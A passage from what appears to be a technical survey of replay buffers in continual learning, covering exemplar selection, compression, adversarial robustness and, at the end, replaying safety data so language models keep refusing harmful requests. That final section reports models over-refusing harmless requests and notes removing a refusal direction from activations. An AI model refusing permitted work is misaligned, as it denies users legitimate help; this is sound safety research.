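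The frozen network gives CARES information that the learner-based selectors lack. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, so the frozen network has already trained on correct labels for its classes. It can place a mislabelled photograph near others of its true class, far from those that share its wrong label. This may be why, with wrong labels, CARES leads BCSR by 8.65 points on Tiny-ImageNet but by only 1.42 on CIFAR-100. CARES did about equally well on CIFAR-100 with three pretrained networks, but all three had learned from large collections of photographs. A suitable network may not exist for medical scans or radar images.

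### Purity against diversity

A learner without a pretrained network can use its own losses to look for wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn correctly labelled examples first, so an example with a small loss is more likely to have the right label. But small-loss examples tend to resemble one another, so a buffer full of them lacks variety.

Bang, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Online Continual Learning on a Contaminated Data Stream with Blurry Task Boundaries*, try to balance the two aims with a method called PuriDivER. Each time an example arrives, it joins the buffer and the example with the highest score leaves. The score is

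$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{loss}+\alpha\cdot\text{average similarity to exemplars with the same label}$$

Here are three candidates labelled "ship", with invented values:

| | Loss | Similarity | Score, α = 0.1 | Score, α = 0.5 | Score, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ship | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Unusual ship | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Truck | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.71 | 1.55 | 0.39 |

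At α = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the truck has the highest score, so the rule discards it first. It next discards the unusual ship at α = 0.1 and the ordinary one at α = 0.5. At α = 0.9, the rule gives variety so much weight that it discards the ordinary ship and keeps the truck.

PuriDivER sets α to 0.5 divided by the current batch's average loss, up to a maximum of 0.5. Early in training, when losses are high, it mostly favours correct labels, and later it gives more weight to variety.

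Storing one mislabelled image of a truck can do lasting damage. In the CIFAR experiments, the learner trained on the buffer for 256 epochs after each task, so it repeated the error 256 times per task for as long as the image stayed in the buffer. PuriDivER tries to limit the damage from mislabelled images that enter the buffer. During replay, it partly replaces suspicious labels with the network's own predictions if the network is confident. Otherwise, it ignores the label and trains the network to give consistent answers for altered versions of the image.

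Bang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500 exemplars. Every class appeared in every task, but in changing proportions. Rainbow Memory, one of the baselines, aims for diversity by choosing examples at regular steps of the model's uncertainty. The columns give the share of wrong labels, spread evenly over the other classes:

| | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reservoir sampling | 54.5% | 39.2% | 28.7% |
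| Rainbow Memory | 57.1% | 46.5% | 33.5% |
| PuriDivER, selection only | 61.8% | 55.4% | 46.9% |
| PuriDivER, complete | 61.3% | 59.2% | 52.4% |

Selection alone gains 16.2 points over reservoir sampling when 40% of the labels are wrong, and 18.2 points when 60% are wrong. These are among the largest gains from any storage rule discussed so far. A random exemplar from clean data is at worst uninformative, but when 60% of the labels are wrong, most random exemplars train the network on a wrong label.

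Giving variety too much weight undoes the gain. With 20% wrong labels and α fixed at 0.5, more than 95% of the buffer's labels were correct and accuracy was 60.5%. With α at 0.6, fewer than half of the labels were correct and accuracy fell to 29.5%. A random buffer would have had about 80% correct labels, so the diversity rule was selecting mislabelled examples more often than chance. Giving purity too much weight also lowered accuracy, but only to 57.4% at α = 0.1.

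The loss is less useful for spotting wrong labels when the errors follow a pattern. In another test, 40% of the labels were wrong, and most of the wrong labels for a class named the same other class. PuriDivER's selection reached 46.4% accuracy, about the same as Rainbow Memory's 46.2%. A network can learn a consistent error almost as easily as a correct label, so the loss on a mislabelled example is probably just as small. On two collections of web images with an estimated 20% of natural labelling errors, the complete PuriDivER method was 2.7 and 1.4 points better than the best alternative.

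### Equal slots and unequal forgetting

Giving every class the same number of exemplars does not make the network remember all classes equally well. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, measured how unevenly networks forget when the buffer holds the same number of randomly chosen images from each class. They examined 1,200 training steps on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, each adding new classes, with varied class orders and buffer sizes. Even the smallest buffer kept 8% of each class's images, or 40 per class on CIFAR-100.

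The experiments measure forgetting as the share of a class's original accuracy that the network has lost. If accuracy falls from 80% to 20% on cars and from 80% to 72% on ships, forgetting is 0.75 for cars and 0.10 for ships, a gap of 0.65. The average gap between the most and least forgotten classes was 0.55 to 0.71, depending on the dataset and step. The average gap between the more forgotten half of the classes and the other half was 0.25 to 0.28.

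Some of this gap would appear by chance, because CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class and the researchers sorted the classes by their measured forgetting. But the gradients during training largely predicted this order. For each class, Tamajo and colleagues compared the gradient on its exemplars with the gradient on all of its original images, and measured how much the difference worked against remembering the class. The average rank correlation between this measure and forgetting was 0.86 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 to 0.68 on Tiny-ImageNet.

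The same number of exemplars can therefore represent one class well and another badly. How well they represent a class can also change as new data arrives. For example, an adequate set of car exemplars might become inadequate once the model starts learning about trucks. When new data disturbed a class's outputs more, that class's exemplars also tended to have more misleading gradients, and controlled experiments suggest that the disturbance is partly the cause.

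This would be a reason to give vulnerable classes more slots, or more carefully chosen exemplars, instead of an equal share. A learner cannot use the measure to make that choice, because computing it requires all the original images of the old classes and the gradients from training on the next task, neither of which the learner has when it fills its buffer.

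## Compressing stored images, or storing none

The rules compared so far measure the buffer in images, but a device's storage is limited in bytes. With a fixed number of bytes, a learner can keep a few sharp images or many degraded ones. It can also replace real images with a few synthetic ones, or store no images and rely on the training method to avoid forgetting the old classes. Researchers have tried all of these approaches but have rarely measured how they affect robustness.

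### A budget in bytes

A raw CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three one-byte colour values each, so it takes up 3,072 bytes. A buffer of 200 such images takes up 614,400 bytes, and the same space could hold:

| Format | Bytes per image | Images | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3,072 | 200 | 20 |
| 16 levels per colour value instead of 256 | 1,536 | 400 | 40 |
| Half resolution (16 × 16) | 768 | 800 | 80 |
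| JPEG, at a tenth of the raw size | 307 | 2,000 | 200 |

The JPEG row assumes that compression shrinks images by a factor of ten and that the learner stores the format's fixed tables only once. An ordinary JPEG file includes its own copy of these tables, which takes up roughly 600 bytes and would cancel much of the space saved on such small images.

Mi and colleagues found that class-incremental robust accuracy rose by about two points each time a buffer of randomly chosen images doubled in size. If degraded images were as useful as the originals, storing images at half resolution would therefore add about four points, and storing them as JPEGs between six and seven. With the same network and 200 exemplars, the best combination of selection and calibration added only 1.99 points.

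Degraded images are less useful, but how much less depends on the format. On the 0–255 scale, sixteen evenly spaced levels are 17 apart, so rounding changes a colour value by at most 8. This equals the usual attack limit, so an adversarially trained network already has to tolerate changes of this size. Halving the resolution can do much more damage. If one pixel in a 2 × 2 block is white and the others are black, averaging turns the block dark grey and changes the white pixel by 191.

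Weißflog, Protzel and Neubert (2024), in *FETCH*, found that simple compression, such as rounding to fewer levels, worked better than deep autoencoders. FETCH compresses the outputs of a pretrained network's early layers instead of the images. This would complicate adversarial training, because the attack limit applies to colour values and has no simple equivalent for these outputs.

### Number against quality

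Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Memory Replay with Data Compression for Continual Learning*, used JPEG compression to fit more images into a replay buffer. With 100 classes of ImageNet, a buffer with room for 20 original images per class held 37 per class at JPEG quality 90, 85 at quality 50 and 200 at quality 10.

Accuracy was highest at intermediate quality levels. It peaked at quality 50 with LUCIR, a replay method that uses distillation, and at 75 with PODNet, a similar method. At quality 10, many compressed images had features unlike those of any original, so replaying them trained the network on unrepresentative examples.

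Finding the best compression quality by trial would mean training on the whole sequence several times. Wang and colleagues instead compare the volume that the images' feature vectors span before and after compression, and choose the lowest quality at which the ratio of the two volumes is within 0.5 of 1. In two dimensions, two feature vectors of length 1 at an angle of 30° span a parallelogram with an area of 0.50. If compression widens the angle to 40°, the area becomes 0.64 and the ratio is 1.29, which passes. At 60° the ratio is 1.73, which fails. The rule picked the same qualities as the trials.

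The learner started with 50 classes and received the rest in 5, 10 or 25 steps. These are clean accuracies, averaged over all the steps:

| | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LUCIR | 70.84% | 68.32% | 61.44% |
| LUCIR with JPEG | 73.56% | 72.70% | 70.53% |
| PODNet | 75.54% | 74.33% | 68.31% |
| PODNet with JPEG | 78.08% | 76.02% | 72.72% |

The rows without JPEG come from earlier papers, so the gains may be exaggerated. When Wang and colleagues ran both versions themselves, using LUCIR with an add-on called DDE, JPEG added 2.08, 2.55 and 4.22 points.

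Compression can make selection unnecessary. On a dataset of 200 bird species with 30 training images each, compressing the images at quality 94 let all 30 from each old species fit into the space of 20 originals. Accuracy with LUCIR rose by about two points.

### Synthetic prototypes

Nguyen, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-efficient Continual Learning with Prototypical Exemplar Condensation*, go further and store as little as one synthetic image per class. Their method, ProtoCore, starts from the class's prototype, which is the average feature vector of its real images. It then searches for an image whose features match. The search adjusts a code z, which a pretrained image generator turns into an image s = g(z), to minimise

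$$d\big(f(s),\,p\big) + d\big(f(s),\,f(\hat{s})\big) + d\big(f(s),\,\hat{p}\big)$$

Here f is the feature extractor and d is the mean squared error. The first term pulls the image towards the prototype p of a class in the current task. The other two terms keep it close to the stored synthetic image ŝ and the stored real prototype p̂, so the exemplars don't drift as the network changes. One image is not enough to train a classifier, so ProtoCore adds random noise to the image's features and trains on the resulting variants.

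The buffer therefore holds synthetic images and one prototype per class. A prototype of 512 four-byte numbers, the usual size for a ResNet-18, takes up 2,048 bytes, two thirds the size of a raw CIFAR image. Nguyen and colleagues list 0.26 megabytes of storage for ProtoCore on CIFAR-100, compared with 6.20 megabytes for methods that keep 20 real images per class. The 0.26 megabytes can't include the image generator, and it is less than the 0.31 megabytes needed to store one raw image for each of the 100 classes.

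The table gives final clean accuracy. BCSR and PBCS use bilevel optimisation to choose which real images to store. ADC stores class prototypes instead of images and corrects the prototypes as the network changes.

| | Images per class | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 50 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 tasks | ImageNet, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADC | none | 18.68% | 11.28% | 14.58% | 5.97% |
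| BCSR | 20 real | 31.52% | 13.42% | 16.84% | 5.05% |
| PBCS | 20 real | 35.95% | 14.57% | 18.12% | 6.01% |
| ProtoCore | 1 synthetic | 18.26% | 12.31% | 14.62% | 6.57% |
| ProtoCore | 5 synthetic | 31.17% | 15.29% | 17.31% | 9.03% |
| ProtoCore | 20 real, 1 synthetic | 37.51% | 24.11% | 27.11% | 14.22% |

Five synthetic images do about as well as 20 real ones chosen by BCSR, and better on the longest sequence. But a single synthetic image does no better than ADC on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, and only slightly better elsewhere.

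No two rows use exactly the same number of bytes. The closest are PBCS and ProtoCore with 20 real images and one synthetic one. ProtoCore leads by 1.56 points with ten tasks and by 9.54 with 50, but it also trains the network with different losses. Isolating the value of synthesis would require running ProtoCore's training with five real images per class, such as those nearest the prototype.

The baselines also look weak. CSReL scored only 22.71% here on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, well below BCSR and PBCS, although it did better than both in Tong and colleagues' experiments. All of these accuracies are for unattacked images.

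### Why condensed images might lose robustness

ProtoCore is a form of dataset distillation, which synthesises a small dataset so that a model trained on it does well on the original data. The usual objective is accuracy on clean images, which doesn't require the synthetic images to preserve what adversarial training needs.

Suppose the decision boundary is at 0 and two real car images lie at 0.3 and 1.7 on the correct side, so their average is at 1.0. An attacker who can move an image by 0.5 can push the car at 0.3 across the boundary, but not the average. Adversarial training on the real cars would move the boundary away from them, but training on the average alone probably would not.

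Matching features may cause another problem, because very different images can have the same features. Searching for an image with given features resembles an adversarial attack, and the search might match them through faint patterns that a small change would erase. ProtoCore's generator probably limits this by producing natural-looking images, but nobody has tested its exemplars under attack.

The most direct evidence comes from Xue, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*. They began with the obvious remedy. SRe²L, an existing method, recovers synthetic images from a network trained on the real data, so they made that network robust by adversarial training with a limit of just 1/255. Their own method, GUARD, instead penalises the curvature of the loss during distillation. It rests on an approximate bound:

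$$\max_{\|v\|\le\rho} \ell(x+v) \;\lesssim\; \ell(x) + \rho\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\| + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2 \lambda_1(x)$$

The attacker can add any change v up to size ρ, and λ₁ is the greatest curvature of the loss around the image. With ρ = 0.5, a gradient of 0.2 and a curvature of 4, an attack can raise the loss by up to 0.60. Reducing the curvature to 1 lowers this maximum to 0.225.

Xue and colleagues ignore the gradient term because they assume that the loss is convex and the gradient is small, but neither is certain for a deep network. The gradient term also matters more, relative to the curvature term, when attacks are weaker. At ρ = 0.05 in the same example, the gradient term contributes 0.010, while a curvature of 4 contributes only 0.005.

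They trained ResNet-18 networks on distilled versions of ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 image per class: SRe²L | 27.97% | 12.05% | 12.12% |
| 1 image per class: SRe²L from a robust network | 11.61% | 10.03% | 10.03% |
| 1 image per class: GUARD | 37.49% | 16.22% | 15.81% |
| 10 images per class: SRe²L | 42.42% | 4.76% | 4.99% |
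| 10 images per class: SRe²L from a robust network | 12.81% | 9.93% | 9.96% |
| 10 images per class: GUARD | 57.93% | 23.87% | 19.69% |

With SRe²L, going from one to ten synthetic images per class raised clean accuracy by 14.45 points but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 7.13 points, to half the accuracy of random guessing. Random real exemplars had the opposite effect in Mi and colleagues' experiments, but those learners were also trained to resist attacks.

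With the remedy based on a robust network, accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, even on clean images. Xue and colleagues suggest that adversarial training blurs the classes together and that distillation magnifies the effect. But training against such a mild attack shouldn't ruin a network, so the problem may lie in how SRe²L recovers images from it.

GUARD's gain of 14.70 points under AutoAttack with ten images per class is large, but its 58.67% accuracy under another attack, CW, is suspicious because it is higher than its accuracy on clean images. An attack that raises accuracy isn't working properly, at least against this network.

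Xue and colleagues distilled fixed datasets rather than a sequence of tasks, and the continual experiments on JPEG and ProtoCore measured only clean accuracy. It is therefore unknown how robust a continual learner would be if it replayed compressed or synthetic images. Compression could help, at least in its simpler forms, because robust learning needs more examples than ordinary learning, and the best trade-off may therefore shift towards more images of lower quality. Repeating the JPEG experiment with adversarial training and AutoAttack would test this directly.

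### Turning new images into stand-ins for old classes

A learner can also rehearse old classes without any stored images. Honda (2025), in *Adversarial Pseudo-replay for Exemplar-free Class-incremental Learning*, makes stand-ins by altering the new task's images. The method, APR, works like this:

1. Before a new task, it finds the 200 new images whose features are closest to each old class's prototype. It records only their positions in the dataset and the random crops and flips applied to them.
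2. During training, it alters these images so that the old network's features for them move towards the prototype, with some noise added to the target for variety.
3. It trains the new network to match the old network's outputs for the old classes on the altered images.
4. After the task, it uses altered images to measure how the features have shifted and corrects the stored prototypes to match.

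An altered image of a truck might thus stand in for an image of a car. APR trains the network to respond to the altered image as the old network did, without labeling it a car. RAR does the reverse and alters stored images of old classes to resemble new ones. APR also puts no limit on its changes, which are visible as noise.

On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, APR reached a final accuracy of 57.94%, compared with 53.27% for the best earlier method in Honda's tests and 78.69% for joint training. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the stand-ins improved accuracy only when the attack had altered them. Final accuracy was 62.88% with altered images, 58.85% with the same images unaltered and 60.47% with no stand-ins. APR took 31.0 hours to train, compared with 13.5 for ADC.

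A method that stores no images can still need a lot of memory. For its best results, APR also keeps a covariance matrix for each class, which describes how the class's features vary together. With 512 features, each matrix takes up 1.05 megabytes, as much as 341 raw CIFAR images. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a learner with that much space per class could keep two thirds of the data instead. Honda recognises the problem and compresses the matrices to about 3% of their size, which lowered the ImageNet result by only 0.22 points. Each compressed matrix still takes up as much space as about 11 CIFAR images. Classifying by the nearest prototype needs no matrix at test time, and it still reached 56.29% on CIFAR-100.

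These results also cast doubt on the comparison between ProtoCore and methods that store nothing. ADC scored 52.59% on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks in Honda's experiments but 18.68% in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments. That gap is far larger than any difference between selection rules, so we can't judge the value of stored images by comparing results across papers.

Despite its name, APR uses the attack only to reduce forgetting, not as a defence, and Honda measures accuracy on clean images. The network learns to copy an old network that had no protection against attacks, so there is no reason to expect it to be robust.

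### Preserving robustness through the loss

FLAIR, the method by Cho and colleagues, does aim at robustness and can run with or without a buffer. Its main idea is to preserve how much an attack changes the network's outputs. Let f be the current network, f′ the network before the new task and δ the change made by the attack. The loss pulls

$$f(x+\delta) - f(x) \quad\text{towards}\quad f'(x+\delta) - f'(x)$$

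Suppose an attack lowers the car logit from 3.0 to 2.6 in the old network and from 2.0 to 0.5 in the new one. The loss penalises the growth in the drop from 0.4 to 1.5. A separate distillation term penalises the fall in the clean logit from 3.0 to 2.0. For small perturbations, the drop depends on the gradient and curvature of the output in the direction of the attack, so preserving the drop keeps the network about as flat in that direction as before.

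The direction of this term's perturbation matters. On Split-CIFAR-100 with 2,000 exemplars, accuracy under PGD-20 was 10.62% without the perturbation, 12.26% with uniform random noise and 15.92% with an adversarial perturbation. The drawback was that the network learned each new task less well.

The paper compares a distillation baseline, I-RSLAD, with replay (ER), but the table's caption gives both a buffer of 2,000 images, so the comparison does not test distillation without stored images. On Split-CIFAR-10 with MobileNet-v2, I-RSLAD reached 26.23% under PGD-20, compared with 23.07% for ER, but it was 11.99 points less accurate on clean images. On Split-CIFAR-100, ER was more robust.

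The table may also be unreliable. Plain adversarial training scored 18.65% on clean images, about what a network gets by remembering only the last task. In Cho and colleagues' earlier results, the same approach scored 56.87% with a ResNet-18 and 2,000 exemplars. Some rows in the table may have come from runs without a buffer.

A better comparison appears in the first version of their paper, *Class Incremental Learning for Adversarial Robustness*. It gives accuracy under AutoAttack on Split-CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 with different buffer sizes:

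| | 200 exemplars | 500 exemplars | 2,000 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 17.25% | 18.86% | 23.88% |
| iCaRL | 21.76% | 22.73% | 27.42% |
| FLAIR, first version | 23.75% | 25.62% | 28.02% |

With 200 exemplars, FLAIR is about as robust as ER with 2,000, and slightly more accurate on clean images (54.93% against 52.84%). Changing the loss therefore helped about as much as storing ten times as many exemplars. The ER figure for 200 exemplars is close to Mi and colleagues' result.

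The later version of FLAIR averaged 17.02% accuracy under AutoAttack over four runs, with no buffer. ER with 500 stored images reached 17.71%, but its clean accuracy was 10.87 points lower than FLAIR's. The old network's responses to new images thus seem to preserve about as much robustness as replaying 500 stored images does in ER.

### Storing directions instead of images

*Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* describes double gradient projection, which stores a list of directions for each layer of the network instead of images or prototypes. The method removes those directions from every later weight update.

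If all of a layer's inputs from old tasks lie along (1, 0, 0), an update of (0.5, 0.2, −0.1) to its weights would change the layer's output for them. Removing the part along the stored direction leaves (0, 0.2, −0.1), which has no effect on old inputs. With $X^l$ as the old tasks' inputs to layer l and $\Delta W^l$ as the change in its weights, the method aims for

$$X^{l}\,\Delta W^{l} \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial X^{l}}{\partial X}\,\Delta W^{l} \approx 0$$

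The left condition preserves the outputs, as in an earlier method called gradient projection memory (GPM). The right condition preserves the outputs' sensitivity to changes in the original image X, so if training has made the network insensitive to small changes, it should stay that way.

To save computation, the method preserves only the sum of the sensitivities over all pixels, which is a much weaker guarantee than preserving each one. Two pixels with sensitivities of 0.1 and 0.1 have the same sum as two with 5.1 and −4.9, but an attacker can do far more damage in the second case by raising one pixel's value and lowering the other's.

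The experiment on Split-CIFAR-100 used ten tasks and a small network trained to keep the loss insensitive to changes in the image. GEM, a baseline, stores 200 images per task and uses them to block updates that would raise the loss on old tasks.

| | Images stored by the end | Clean | PGD, limit 4/255 | AutoAttack, limit 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | none | 19.4% | 12.8% | 10.3% |
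| GEM | 2,000 | 47.7% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| GPM | none | 53.7% | 36.6% | 34.4% |
| Double gradient projection | none | 48.0% | 39.2% | 36.6% |

Under AutoAttack, double gradient projection is 15.4 points ahead of GEM, but GPM, which has no measure aimed at robustness, is already 13.2 points ahead. Protecting the sensitivities adds the other 2.2 points but lowers accuracy on clean images by 5.7, probably because each extra protected direction leaves the network less freedom to learn new tasks.

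The comparison is weak evidence about exemplars in general. GEM uses its stored images only to block updates, whereas ER trains on them. Every task also had its own first layer and its own classifier, so old and new classes never competed. The attacks were also weaker than usual.

The directions take up space too. One layer has 2,048 inputs, so each direction stored for it takes up 8,192 bytes, as much as 2.7 images. GEM's 2,000 images take up the same space as 750 such directions.

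### How much room is left for choosing exemplars

FLAIR's results give a rough idea of what better exemplars could add in the class-incremental setting. On Split-CIFAR-10, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 17.02% with no buffer, 24.11% with 500 exemplars and 27.65% with 2,000. The first 500 exemplars add about seven points even with a good loss, but quadrupling the buffer adds only another 3.5. To gain those 3.5 points without a larger buffer, a selection rule would have to make 500 images as useful as 2,000, and none of the rules tested under attack has come close to that in this setting. Halving the images' height and width would fit 2,000 in the space of 500 without any selection rule, and would gain as much if the smaller images worked as well.

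The gain may be larger when the model knows which task an image belongs to. In that setting, RAER's filter added about eight points to a learner without distillation. Nobody has tested whether the filter would still help a method like FLAIR, which already preserves much of the old network's behaviour.

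## Replaying safety examples to language models

Fine-tuning a language model on a harmless task can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, safety-trained Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 school maths problems. Afterwards it answered 66.0% of harmful requests. One remedy is to treat the safety training as the first task in a sequence and replay some of its examples, mainly harmful requests paired with refusals.

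Two rates measure how well this works. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, although the "attack" is often a plain request. Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Researchers usually measure it on requests that only sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%, so neither rate means much alone. In the experiments below, another language model judges which answers are harmful and which are refusals.

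### Three tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They trained the models for three epochs on each task's 5,000 examples, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They tested safety with 240 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark.

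Without replay, attack success rose in all six possible task orders:

| | Before fine-tuning | After, mean | After, lowest | After, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 68.7% | 57.9% | 76.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 33.5% | 19.6% | 52.1% |

The final task had a large effect on attack success. Training Llama on science questions as the first task raised attack success to only 10.4%, but the two orders that ended with science questions averaged 47.7%. The damage also occurred without varied tasks, as three rounds of code data alone raised attack success by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

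Fine-tuning also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, Llama refused 72.4% before fine-tuning and 12.3% after. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks seems to have made the model more likely to answer requests in general.

### Stored answers or the original model's outputs

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's replay buffer held 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. They filled it before fine-tuning began, using only requests that the original model already handled properly. In each epoch, the model trained on all 500 of these examples along with the task's 5,000 examples.

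ER trains the model on the stored answers, while DER, in this experiment, only trains it to match the original model's outputs. The loss includes both signals:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(X), Y) + \beta\,\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(X_r), Y_r) + \alpha\,\mathrm{MSE}(f_\theta(X_r), Z_r)$$

X and Y are the new task's inputs and answers, $X_r$ and $Y_r$ are the stored requests and answers, and $Z_r$ holds the original model's logits. CE is cross-entropy and MSE is the mean squared difference. Setting α to 0 and β to 1 gives ER, the reverse gives DER, and setting both to 1 gives DER++. These are the results averaged over three task orders, with XSTest as an easier test of over-refusal:

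| | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: XSTest refusals | Mistral: OR-Bench-Hard refusals | Llama: attack success | Llama: XSTest refusals | Llama: OR-Bench-Hard refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Stored answers (ER) | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Original outputs (DER) | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
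| Both (DER++) | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Training Mistral on stored answers nearly eliminates harmful answers, but the model then refuses two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Training it to match the original outputs has much less effect on either harmful answers or refusals.

The difference comes from the gradients. Suppose the original model gives the first word of a stored refusal a probability of 0.7. The cross-entropy gradient on that word's logit is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, so training on the stored answer raises the logit even if fine-tuning has done no damage yet. Training continues to raise the probability until it is close to 1, and the extra tendency to refuse spreads to other requests, including harmless ones. With output matching, the loss starts at zero and grows only when the probability moves away from 0.7. Output matching can therefore restore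 the model's original behaviour but not improve on it.

Output matching therefore preserves the original model's faults as well as its strengths. Mistral answered about half of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and still answers nearly half afterwards. Llama still refuses about three quarters of the OR-Bench-Hard requests. Whether output matching or storing answers is better depends on the starting model. On Llama, stored answers lower attack success by only 3.7 points more than output matching, but raise XSTest refusals from 4.5% to 24.9%.

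Part of the strong effect of stored answers may come from their weight in training. The formula averages the task loss and the replay loss separately, so a lone exemplar in a batch counts about as much as all the task examples combined. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not try other values of α and β.

The two signals also interfere with each other. On Mistral, adding stored answers lowered attack success by 68.6 points without output matching, but by only 39.6 points with it. Neither signal changed the scores on the three tasks much. Mistral's average code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, so a developer who tested only the tasks would miss the over-refusal.

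Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also examined the models' activations. Earlier research had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a network's activations, which researchers estimate by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing this direction from Llama eliminated 71% of refusals after output matching but only 6% after training on stored answers. The refusals learned from stored answers may rely on another direction or another layer. Keeping the original direction does not guarantee safety either. On Mistral, output matching left it almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of 0.976, while training on stored answers changed it much more, to 0.718, but led to far lower attack success.

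### Harmless exemplars and over-refusal

A buffer with more harmless requests should reduce over-refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this on Mistral by replacing 100 of the harmful requests with harmless ones, for a 50:50 buffer. They trained with both signals in two of the six task orders:

| | 70:30 buffer | 50:50 buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Order ending with code: attack success | 8.3% | 13.8% |
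| Order ending with code: OR-Bench-Hard refusals | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| Order ending with science: attack success | 6.7% | 7.9% |
| Order ending with science: OR-Bench-Hard refusals | 64.6% | 50.0% |

Over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points, and attack success rose by 1 to 6 points. The smaller rise is three more answers out of 240. Even with the 50:50 buffer, Mistral refused about half of the OR-Bench-Hard requests, compared with 13.0% originally. Switching to that buffer barely affected XSTest refusals. Two runs are too few to find the best ratio. The buffer always held 500 exemplars, so the experiments did not test whether 100 would have been enough.

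Even a small number of refusal examples can make a model refuse harmless requests more often. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), adding 47 refusal examples to harmless fine-tuning data raised over-refusal in English to about five points above the level with SafeGrad, another repair method. The increase was about the same with one copy of each example as with five. With five copies, the model gave slightly fewer harmful answers in Korean than with SafeGrad, but the automated judge may favour explicit refusal phrases, which the examples had taught the model to use. The same concern applies to the attack success rates on Mistral and Llama, since no human checked the judges' decisions there either.

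### Which safety examples to add

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which safety examples are most useful. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions plus 50 to 1,000 examples from a pool of 2,483. A classifier sorted the pool into four types:

- refusals of harmful requests;
- safe but helpful answers to harmful requests;
- refusals of harmless requests;
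- helpful answers to harmless requests.

In a preliminary test with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful answers the most. Behaviour-aware sampling therefore uses only this type, and draws equally from each category of harm, such as violence or theft. This is a simple version of choosing examples for coverage, using named categories instead of a feature space.

The table gives the attack success rate on SALAD-Bench for harmful requests modified to get past refusals. Without safety examples, the rate was about 58%.

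| Examples added | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.73% | 38.67% | 27.39% | 14.36% | 8.70% | 7.12% |
| Equal categories | 49.49% | 37.06% | 23.40% | 13.32% | 8.42% | 6.37% |
| Equal categories, refusals only | 46.94% | 31.42% | 20.39% | 11.87% | 7.79% | 6.25% |

The full method beats random choice by at most about seven points, with 100 or 150 examples, and by less than one point with 500 or more. By interpolation, 100 chosen examples do about as well as 130 random ones, and 150 do about as well as 200. Going from 50 to 500 random examples lowers attack success by 42 points, so over this range the number of examples matters far more than how they are chosen. But over-refusal also rose noticeably with more examples, so a developer may have good reason to use few.

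The paper's headline claim of a 41% reduction in harmfulness with 0.05% extra data is misleading. The smallest addition in the paper was 50 examples, or 0.25%. The 41% figure matches a result with 100 examples, or 0.5%, compared with adding no safety examples. Adding 100 random examples already reduced harmfulness by 22%.

Llama 2 7B also appears to be the base version, without safety training. If so, the examples taught it to refuse instead of preserving refusals it had already learned. The method still helped on the safety-trained version of Llama 3. With 50 examples, the average harm score was 1.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.28 when the examples were chosen at random.

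Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, argue that which safety examples work best depends on the model. They divided harmful requests into "easy" ones, which the model already refused, and "hard" ones, which it answered. They paired every request with the same refusal sentence, so only the requests differed. Across three models, adding the hard requests during fine-tuning gave lower attack success than adding the easy ones.

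DataRx turns this into a score. It measures how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for typical refusals rather than harmful answers, first with the stored refusal and then with the model's own answer, and subtracts the second measurement from the first. If the stored refusals to two requests both measure 0.30 and the model's own answers measure 0.25 and −0.20, the scores are 0.05 and 0.50. DataRx chooses the second request because the model has more to learn from it.

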